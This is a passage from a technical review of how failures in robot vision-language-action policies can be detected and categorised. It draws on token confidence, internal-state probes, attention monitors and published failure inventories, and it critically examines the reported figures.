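A linear readout of the original policy's internal vectors is a simpler alternative to retraining and leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged. It reached an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.74 for the retrained policy's average confidence. With only 100 test rollouts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.20, so retraining may have no advantage. On the 50 rollouts used to choose settings, the linear readout scored higher, at 0.70 compared with 0.63 for the retrained policy.

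Retraining shows that OpenVLA can express some of this information in its token probabilities if the loss rewards it. However, the method took its failure images only from the last 130 steps of each failed rollout, a quarter of the time limit. By then, many of the robots had probably been stuck for some time, so the training may have taught the policy to lower its confidence when it is already stuck rather than when it is about to make a mistake.

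### Information that doesn't reach the action

A policy may send the arm to the wrong place even when its internal vectors still encode the right one. *ProbeAct* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OpenVLA-OFT with a probe, a small network trained to predict a chosen quantity from a policy's internal vectors. Here the probe predicted the positions of the objects relevant to the task. It took as input the vectors for the image patches at layer 8 of the language model, and the simulator supplied the correct positions for 50,000 training examples.

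The experimenters then ran 300 LIBERO-Plus episodes with altered object layouts. They compared two distances from the target: that of the probe's estimate and that of the place where the gripper first closed.

| Episodes | Error of the probe | Error of the gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 3.4 cm | 7.8 cm |
| Failed | 10.4 cm | 34.9 cm |

In failed episodes, the probe's estimate was much closer to the target than the gripper was. (The paper's text gives the probe's error in these episodes as 12.4 cm instead of 10.4 cm.) Zhang, Park and colleagues conclude that the policy perceives the scene accurately but fails when it turns features into movement.

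The result establishes that information about the object's position is available at layer 8, so a monitor could use it, but not that the policy had located the object and then ignored it. The probe's error was three times as large in failures as in successes, and a robot that missed a cup by 10 cm would still fail to grasp it. The probe is also a network with four hidden layers and its own training data, so it could have learned to compute the object's position from image features that the policy never uses for that purpose.

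OpenVLA-OFT has no token probabilities, so the experiment can't show that a confident token policy retains the position of an object it misses. The experiment does suggest a different kind of warning, based on a mismatch between the gripper and the object. ProbeAct raises an alarm if the gripper closes completely, or if the arm rises while the object's estimated position stays the same. It then pushes the arm away from the spot and lets the policy try again.

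The intervention raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on LIBERO-Plus from 69.6% to 74.1%. On altered versions of the Goal suite, it turned 151 of 2,591 attempts from failure to success. From the reported totals, another 73 apparently succeeded only without it, so some corrections probably did harm. The check starts only once the gripper is near a tracked object, so it is unclear how it would respond to a firm grasp of the wrong object 35 cm away.

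#### Attention to the right object

A monitor can also use attention to compare the policy's internal state with the scene. *OGAM* (2026) measures how much a policy attends to particular objects and tests the monitor with reworded instructions. OpenVLA completed all ten tasks with the original instructions but succeeded in only 63 of 130 attempts with reworded ones. The monitor stopped 58 of the 67 failed attempts and 3 of the 63 successful ones.

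The scene and starting position of each task never changed, so the monitor can't have succeeded by recognising difficult layouts. When the wording of an instruction sends the arm to the wrong object, the policy's attention may therefore contain a clear trace of the error. In most of the failures that the monitor failed to detect, the policy attended to the right object but the gripper missed it.

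Attention may also change after a missed grasp. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies policies that continue as if holding an object. In representative rollouts of one task, the policy attended less to the gripper and the target, and more to the background, during such a failure than during a clean success.

#### Features that the policy acts on

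A probe can find information that has no effect on the policy. To test for an effect, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues changed the policy's internal vectors while the robot was running (*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, 2026). They first used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. They named a feature after a fact, such as "gripper near the bowl", only if the fact was true almost every time the feature was active.

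For 12 of 14 movement features in OpenVLA, holding the feature at a high value raised the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction from 0–25% to 92–100%. Random features of the same size did not steer the arm, so OpenVLA acts on the movement features.

Named features can also suggest what went wrong. In one failed attempt to pick up a bowl, the feature for closing the gripper activated but the feature for being near the bowl did not. This pattern would distinguish a decision to close too early from a wrong estimate of the bowl's position.

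*Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Yang and Mokalla, describes a probe trained to predict the direction of movement from π0.5's internal vectors. The probe's confidence was the best failure signal they tested, better than features based on attention or the state of the gripper. Comparison with a probe trained on random labels showed that the signal depended on meaningful direction labels. The probe gives a flow-based policy an informative signal similar to a token probability. But the analysis summarised each episode as a whole, and if the arm was barely moving in many failures, its direction would be hard to predict for that reason alone.

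### Recognising a hard task

A readout can reach a high AUROC without distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. Suppose a test has equal numbers of rollouts from two tasks, one with a success rate of 80% and the other 20%. A readout that recognises only the task, and assigns a higher risk to every rollout of the harder one, has an AUROC of 0.80. OpenVLA's success rates on the easiest and hardest LIBERO-10 tasks are almost this far apart.

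Holding out tasks makes this harder, because the readout is not trained on outcomes from the test tasks. It might still detect that a held-out task resembles a hard training task.

The Franka recordings provide a better control because each task has as many successes as failures, so recognising the task does not help predict the outcome. The token readout's AUROC was 23 to 26 points lower on these recordings than for π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, though task recognition may not explain the whole gap, since the robot, cameras and training data also differ. The best internal-state readout still reached an AUROC of 79.9% on seen Franka tasks and 68.4% on held-out ones. The policy's internal state therefore contains information about individual attempts, and the token readout recovers less of it than the best internal-state readout does.

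*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trains a scorer on successful demonstrations to estimate how familiar an internal state is at a given step number, then converts the score into a probability of success. For π0.5 on LIBERO, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.731 for a linear readout trained on outcomes.

Huang, Gu and colleagues report a separate Brier score for each of three tasks on a real arm. All three scores are worse than those of a constant forecast of each task's own success rate, calculated here from their counts.

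| Task | Successes | VLAConf | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Duck into a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

A lower Brier score is better. The constant forecast has the advantage of using the test results, and the Brier score also penalises probabilities that are too high or too low overall. VLAConf might therefore still rank attempts better than chance, but its probabilities were not useful within any of these tasks.

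Using a readout to choose actions is a more direct test of whether it tracks progress. For three held-out LIBERO-10 tasks, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues sampled ten actions from OpenVLA at each step, simulated each one's result, and carried out the action with the best forecast. The success rate rose from about 42% to 55%. All ten candidates belong to the same attempt, so a readout that recognised only the task would rank them equally. The random sampling itself could also have helped, by freeing a robot that was stuck. A readout trained directly on outcomes reached 50% with the same sampling, which suggests the quality of the forecast mattered too, although the difference is small.

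### Reacting to a robot that is already stuck

Cutting rollouts to equal length doesn't rule out the third explanation. If every rollout is cut to 200 steps, the length of the shortest success, and a robot gets stuck at step 120, the readout can still recognise a stuck robot in the last 80 steps.

The examples from Francis-Meretzki and colleagues fit this explanation. Their readouts reliably detected robots that were stuck or moving slowly back and forth, and in a failed rollout the alarm came once the policy was stuck. In an example from *SAFE*, the alarm also came once OpenVLA got stuck while picking up the alphabet soup.

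In one successful rollout, OpenVLA had to put the soup and the tomato sauce in a basket. The predicted risk rose around step 140, when the robot got stuck trying to drop the soup, and fell after the robot recovered around step 275. It rose again at step 336, as the robot prepared to grasp the second item. Nothing had yet gone wrong with that item, so the readout had apparently learned that grasps are risky, and not only that stuck robots tend to fail.

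The training labels can build in this kind of delay. Ahmed and colleagues, who report an AUROC of 0.991 for π0.5, label a failed attempt as failing from the earlier of two points, the last time the robot drops the object or the time by which a set share of successful attempts had reached a stage that the failed attempt never reaches. Many of the positive examples therefore show a robot that is already behind schedule. *INSIGHT* has a similar limitation, because its human annotator marked steps where the robot was already making no progress.

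A readout given the step number can also base its confidence on elapsed time. VLAConf's Brier score for π0.5 was 0.088 without the step number, close to the 0.094 of a constant forecast, and improved to 0.067 with it. The step number is legitimately useful because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign afterwards. However, a late step may also count as unfamiliar simply because most demonstrations had finished by then.

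Huang, Gu and colleagues tested whether such a score chooses when to get help better than a fixed time does. They let π0.5 briefly hand control to an expert policy in a limited share of attempts on the Goal suite. The success rate was 88.7% without help. It rose to 94.7% when VLAConf chose the moment in 10% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for help at a fixed time in 9% of attempts. With more frequent help, the fixed time did better, reaching 94.0% with help in 27% of attempts, compared with 92.0% for VLAConf with help in 30%.

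#### How early the warnings come

The strongest evidence for an early signal in the token probabilities comes from Godwin's retrained OpenVLA. At step 130 of a possible 520, its average confidence since the start of the attempt had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for the linear readout of the original policy. Successful rollouts of the original policy lasted roughly 285 steps on average, assuming all its failures ran to the limit. The retrained policy's AUROC of 0.78 at step 260 isn't directly comparable with the step-130 figures, because the fastest successes had already finished.

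| Method | When the warning comes |
|---|---|
| Francis-Meretzki and colleagues | before the task's shortest success, often once the robot is stuck |
| Karli and colleagues, step labels | on average at step 5.6 of about 15 in failed episodes |
| Karli and colleagues, episode outcomes | on average at step 7.9 of about 15 |
| Godwin | AUROC of 0.70 a quarter of the way to the time limit |
| ProbeAct | after the gripper closes on nothing or the object fails to rise |
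| OGAM | median of 10.3 seconds for OpenVLA, saving 39% of the time spent on failures |
| Yang and Mokalla | no time, since the features summarise whole episodes |

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* counts an alarm as early if it comes before the shortest successful run would have ended, but notes that the failure may already be beyond recovery by then. In *INSIGHT*, the readout trained on step labels often triggered a help request while the robot was still drifting away from the object. The version trained on outcomes sometimes did so only after progress had stopped.

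Mahato and Ren compared moments within the same failed OpenVLA rollout, which avoids differences in task difficulty. But their training and test data overlapped, so their internal-state readout may have learned when particular attempts tend to fail. None of these experiments scored a readout only on the steps before a confident grasp of the wrong object, when the arm is still moving smoothly and a person could still stop it.

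## Failure inventories from robots and simulators

Several groups have compiled inventories of robot failures by watching recordings of failed attempts and sorting them by type. These inventories give the frequency with which robots miss a grasp, freeze, or carry on after a failed step, but they rarely include the policy's token probabilities.

### Erratic failures and steady ones

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) divides failures by whether the policy's successive plans are consistent. In an erratic failure, the plans conflict. A robot might switch between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right until it hits the obstacle. In a task progression failure, the plans agree with each other but don't complete the task. The robot may stall, drift away, or put an object down in the wrong place. The paper calls such behaviour confident because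 the plans are consistent, whether or not the policy gave them a high probability.

Their check on consistency uses the overlap between plans. In the tasks described below, the policy predicts 16 movements and the robot carries out four before the policy predicts the next 16. The old and new plans therefore share 12 movements. The check samples many versions of each plan, measures the distance $D$ between the two sets of samples over the shared movements, and adds up the distances:

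$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=1}^{m} D(\text{old plan}_i,\ \text{new plan}_i)$$

Here $m$ is the number of times the policy has replanned by step $t$. The check raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold that 95% of a set of successful rollouts stay below.

Comparing sets of samples avoids some false alarms. A policy that goes left or right with equal probability may produce a left plan and then a right plan by chance. But each set of samples will be about half left and half right, so the distance between sets is small. The distance is also almost zero when an arm freezes, so the check can't detect that failure.

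Agia and colleagues use a vision-language model to detect failures in which the robot's plans stay consistent. They give the model the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model generates questions about how the robot and objects have moved, answers them, and classifies the attempt as fine or failing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is too slow to prevent a collision but may be fast enough for a robot that has stalled.

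The table shows the percentage of failures that each check detected. In Close Box, two simulated arms fold down the lids of a box, and in Cover Object, they pull a cloth over a box. In Push Chair, a real robot pushes a chair under a table. The last column shows results for a simpler score, the variance of actions sampled from the same observation.

| Task and main type of failure | Consistency | Video | Either check | Action variance |
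|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box, erratic | 99 | 77 | 100 | 26 |
| Close Box, task progression | 65 | 88 | 96 | 25 |
| Cover Object, task progression | 12 | 85 | 88 | 0 |
| Push Chair, types not separated | 80 | 90 | 100 | 60 |

Together, the two checks raised false alarms in 10% to 14% of successful attempts. The Push Chair figures come from only ten failures and ten successes.

The table lists the most common type of failure under each test condition, so some of the 65% may have been erratic failures. Failed rollouts were also longer, which may have helped the consistency check because its total can only grow. Even so, the check detected few failures in Cover Object, where the policy typically let go of the cloth too early, in one smooth movement.

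The closest result to a confident failure is in Cover Object, where action variance raised an alarm in 23% of the successful attempts and none of the failed ones. However, the box was in a new position in nearly all the failures and a familiar one in nearly all the successes, so the low variance may reflect the new position rather than the failure.

All these policies were diffusion policies, which have no token probabilities. The consistency check doesn't transfer directly to OpenVLA, because OpenVLA predicts one command at a time, so its plans never overlap. It could work for π0-FAST if the robot carried out only part of each one-second chunk and the software sampled several chunks instead of always taking the most probable tokens.

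Agia's doctoral thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), keeps the division into two types and repeats that they may not cover every failure. It also describes a way to trace outcomes back to the training data by estimating how much each demonstration raised or lowered the policy's performance. Its proposals for later work include a world model that predicts the results of the robot's actions. These predictions take a lot of computation, so Agia suggests running them only when the policy is uncertain, which means a confident failure wouldn't trigger one.

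### Counting failures on a low-cost arm

In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) categorised failures on a cheap tabletop arm with imprecise motors. They tested π0.5, SmolVLA, Wall-X (another VLA) and ACT on four tasks: moving a pen, sorting coloured blocks, packing snacks into a box and putting a pen in a holder. Each policy trained on 100 demonstrations per task and attempted each task 20 times. Of the 320 attempts, 181 failed.

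An unstable grasp means the robot failed to pick up the object or let it slip. In a repetition loop, the robot repeats movements or swings back and forth without making progress. A state mismatch means the robot continues as though the scene were different from what it is, for example by moving as if it were carrying an object it never picked up. The percentages are shares of each policy's failed attempts.

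| Policy | Failed attempts (of 80) | Unstable grasp | Repetition loop | State mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 53 | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| SmolVLA | 54 | 93% | 94% | 70% |
| Wall-X | 39 | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| π0.5 | 35 | 91% | 91% | 46% |

A fourth category, for imprecise positioning, applied to at most 15% of any policy's failures. According to the paper, each failed attempt has one main failure type, but the counts overlap, because ACT's four shares add up to 300%. In the packing task, every failed attempt by every policy had all three labels in the table. A robot that misses a packet, carries nothing to the box and then keeps trying could get all three, and we can't tell from the totals which problem came first.

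The samples are also small. State mismatches occurred in 16 of π0.5's 35 failures and 24 of Wall-X's 39, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference between π0.5 and ACT is too large to explain that way, and it appears within a single task, block sorting, where 5 of π0.5's 18 failures included a mismatch, compared with all 20 of ACT's.

State mismatch is the category most likely to contain confident failures, but Yu and Qiu infer the policy's error about the state from the robot's movements. They report no token probabilities, and π0.5, SmolVLA and ACT don't produce any. Repetition loops are equally ambiguous, because an arm may swing back and forth between two almost equally probable movements or repeat the same missed grasp with high confidence each time.

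#### How the tests shape the inventory

The most common type of failure depends on what the experimenters vary. *VG-Steer* (2026) labels each attempt by the first event that ended it, so the categories don't overlap and the labels preserve some of the order of events. When the experimenters varied the object's position, all of one policy's 31 failures were missed grasps of the correct object. When they varied the task, 11 of the same policy's 16 failures were grasps of the wrong object.

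Two studies of the SO-101 arm also reach different conclusions about why policies fail. Yu and Qiu conclude that unstable execution is the main source of failure. *Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026) gave policies instructions that required spatial understanding, such as picking the third object from the left, in new combinations of familiar objects and concepts. When the instructions named the required movement directly in the same scenes, success rose by 28 to 40 percentage points. In many of the failures, therefore, the policy chose the wrong action even though the arm could have carried out the right one. In the new counting tasks, such as leaving exactly two objects in a bowl, three policies failed all 150 attempts, almost always without moving.

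*Failing Forward* (2026) covers a larger set of 424 failed episodes, most of which were failed grasps. In 22.6% the robot attempted nothing, in 5.2% it went for the wrong object, and in 3.8% it released the object too early. Failed grasps were also the most common error in the household tasks of *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026). Wrong-object errors are much more common in tests that deliberately change the instruction, which doesn't contradict their low share here.

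*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) attributes most grasps that close on air to a misalignment of less than a centimetre or a wrongly turned wrist. An error this small could leave the token probabilities almost unchanged, since a centimetre's difference may barely alter the camera image. But an inventory can't confirm this without records of the token probabilities. Watching a failure also doesn't show which of the policy's inputs caused the next movement, so identifying that input requires an experiment that changes one input at a time.

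### Carrying on after a failed step

In *ReViP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on false completion, their term for when a policy continues or stops as if a step had succeeded when it hasn't. They attribute it to proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper. In successful demonstrations, these readings closely track the progress of the task. Whenever the arm is raised and the gripper closed in these demonstrations, the gripper is holding the object and the arm next moves towards the goal. A policy can therefore fit the demonstrations well by relying on these readings and making little use of the camera, much as a policy can rely on its previous action.

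To separate the two inputs, the experimenters made a real gripper close too early, next to a cup. The joint readings then indicated a grasp, while the camera image showed that the robot wasn't holding the cup. π0 moved on towards the goal in 46 of 50 attempts and went back to the cup in 4. When the experimenters replaced the joint readings with zeros, it moved on in 17 attempts and went back in 33.

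This is strong evidence that joint readings cause much of the behaviour in π0. An input of zeros is unusual and may disrupt the policy in other ways, but disruption alone wouldn't obviously send the arm back to the cup. The 17 remaining cases show that a policy can continue without usable joint readings.

*VREgo* (2026) reports an even cleaner intervention on a policy trained on human demonstrations recorded with virtual reality headsets. In one episode, reversing the current grasp state input reversed the first predicted grasp command in 146 of 155 predictions, while blanking the camera image changed nothing. After setting down a cube, the policy opened the gripper on its own in only 9 of 67 episodes. The gripper probably stayed shut for the same reason that the one in the earlier copycat example stayed open.

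#### Why removing the joint readings isn't enough

π0's success rate on the real arm under normal conditions fell from 70% to 40% without joint readings. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) found a larger loss in a policy that received no joint readings. That policy followed recorded demonstrations about as accurately as the full policy, but succeeded in only 18.2% of attempts on LIBERO's Object suite and 2.0% on the long tasks. The experimenters then restarted its failed attempts from just before the grasp. The full policy succeeded in 94.4% of these restarts, and the policy without joint readings succeeded in 5.6%.

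The effect of joint readings varies between setups. π0 lost only 3.7 percentage points on LIBERO when Li and colleagues masked its joint readings. In two other simulators, *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026) found that policies with joint readings generally did worse than vision-only policies.

*ACiT* (2026) argues that a missed grasp shows most clearly in the joint readings, because the gripper closes to its limit and the arm doesn't take the expected load. Camera images can mislead the policy, since the object is still in the workspace and only slightly displaced. The better input for detecting a miss probably depends on the object, because an empty gripper closes several centimetres further than one holding a soup can, but only a few millimetres further than one holding the rim of a bowl.

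#### What happens when the robot drops the object

Li and colleagues also built a benchmark of eight altered LIBERO tasks. In five of them, the simulator forces the gripper open after it has been closed for a set time, so the object falls. The other three swap or move objects. The benchmark includes two policies that generate action tokens, OpenVLA and π0-FAST.

| Policy | Five tasks with a dropped object | All eight tasks |
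|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 13% | 10% |
| π0 | 38% | 36% |
| π0-FAST | 37% | 44% |
| ReViP | 62% | 59% |

ReViP is a version of π0 that also receives information from a second vision-language model, which examines the scene and describes the current stage of the task. ReViP succeeds more often than π0, which suggests that the camera images contained useful information that π0 wasn't using.

OpenVLA did worst although it receives no joint readings, so over-reliance on them can't explain all the failures. Some may reflect weaker manipulation skills. The benchmark counts successes, not how often the robot continued without the object. Forcing the gripper open also briefly changes the joint readings. On a real arm, π0-FAST succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts at two ordinary tasks and in 6 of 20 when the object dropped. Its token probabilities after the drop are unknown.

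### One missed grasp, step by step

In *FoRe*, Peng, Liao and colleagues (2026) propose a possible explanation for how a policy can continue after a missed grasp. The joint readings after the miss resemble those from the part of the demonstrations in which the robot carries the object, so the policy may give carrying movements a higher total probability than movements that retry the grasp. They don't measure these probabilities.

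The following episode, including its probabilities, is invented to illustrate the process. A robot trained on only successful demonstrations is told to put a bowl on a plate, and its gripper comes down slightly to one side of the bowl's rim.

| Moment | Camera image | Joint readings | Next action in the demonstrations | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper beside the rim | looks almost like a correct approach | arm low, fingers open | close the fingers | 0.96 |
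| Fingers closed on air | fingers hide the gap | arm low, fingers almost shut | lift | 0.97 |
| Arm raised | bowl still on the table | arm raised, fingers almost shut | move to the plate | 0.95 |
| Gripper over the plate | plate still empty | arm over the plate, fingers almost shut | open the fingers | 0.97 |
| Fingers open | plate still empty | arm over the plate, fingers open | move away and stop | 0.98 |

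The first two actions are probable because both inputs look much as they did in the demonstrations. The inputs conflict once the arm rises. In the demonstrations, a raised arm with closed fingers always came with a bowl in the gripper, and the next movement was towards the plate. A bowl on the table meant the grasp was still to come, and the next movement was towards the bowl. No demonstration contained both cues, so the training loss doesn't determine which one the policy should follow.

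Suppose the joint readings favour moving to the plate by 99 to 1 and the image favours returning to the bowl by 5 to 1. If the policy combines the two as independent evidence, the odds are about 20 to 1 for the plate, so the plate has a probability of 0.95 and the choice has an entropy of 0.19. A raw token score might look normal even though the image contains clear evidence of the failure. As with the red and blue cups, the entropy would reveal the conflict only if the two cues were closer in strength.

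OpenVLA could make the same mistake from the image alone, because the image also shows the raised arm and closed fingers. In either kind of policy, the conflict may fade as the arm nears the plate and the view looks more like the end of a demonstration. If the arm then stops, the failed attempt could look more certain than a success, as OpenVLA's motionless attempts may have.

#### How often policies try again

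Policies don't always carry on like this. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,178 simulated scenes from failures that policies had produced without deliberate interference, and started new attempts from those scenes. In the easiest category, where the object had hardly moved and the robot only had to repeat the failed action, π0-FAST completed 29.3% of the Spatial tasks, 49.2% of the Object tasks and 56.9% of the Goal tasks. From the normal starting positions, it completed 96.4%, 96.8% and 88.6%.

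The robot may have tried again more often than these figures suggest, because an attempt counts only if the whole task succeeds. The robot also recovered less often when it carried out longer action chunks before taking a new image. During a long chunk, the policy can't react to a missed grasp, even if the camera would show it clearly.

Peng and colleagues add a force sensor to supply the missing information. If the measured force is close to zero when the robot should be carrying an object and the grasp command is active, a controller switches to a separate policy trained to retry. On simulated tasks with a suction gripper, this raised π0.5's success rate from 85.9% to 92.4%, although part of the gain may come from training separate policies for grasping and carrying. The controller doesn't use the policy's action probabilities, so it can catch a missed grasp even when the policy is confident,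 but it wouldn't detect a firm grasp of the wrong object.
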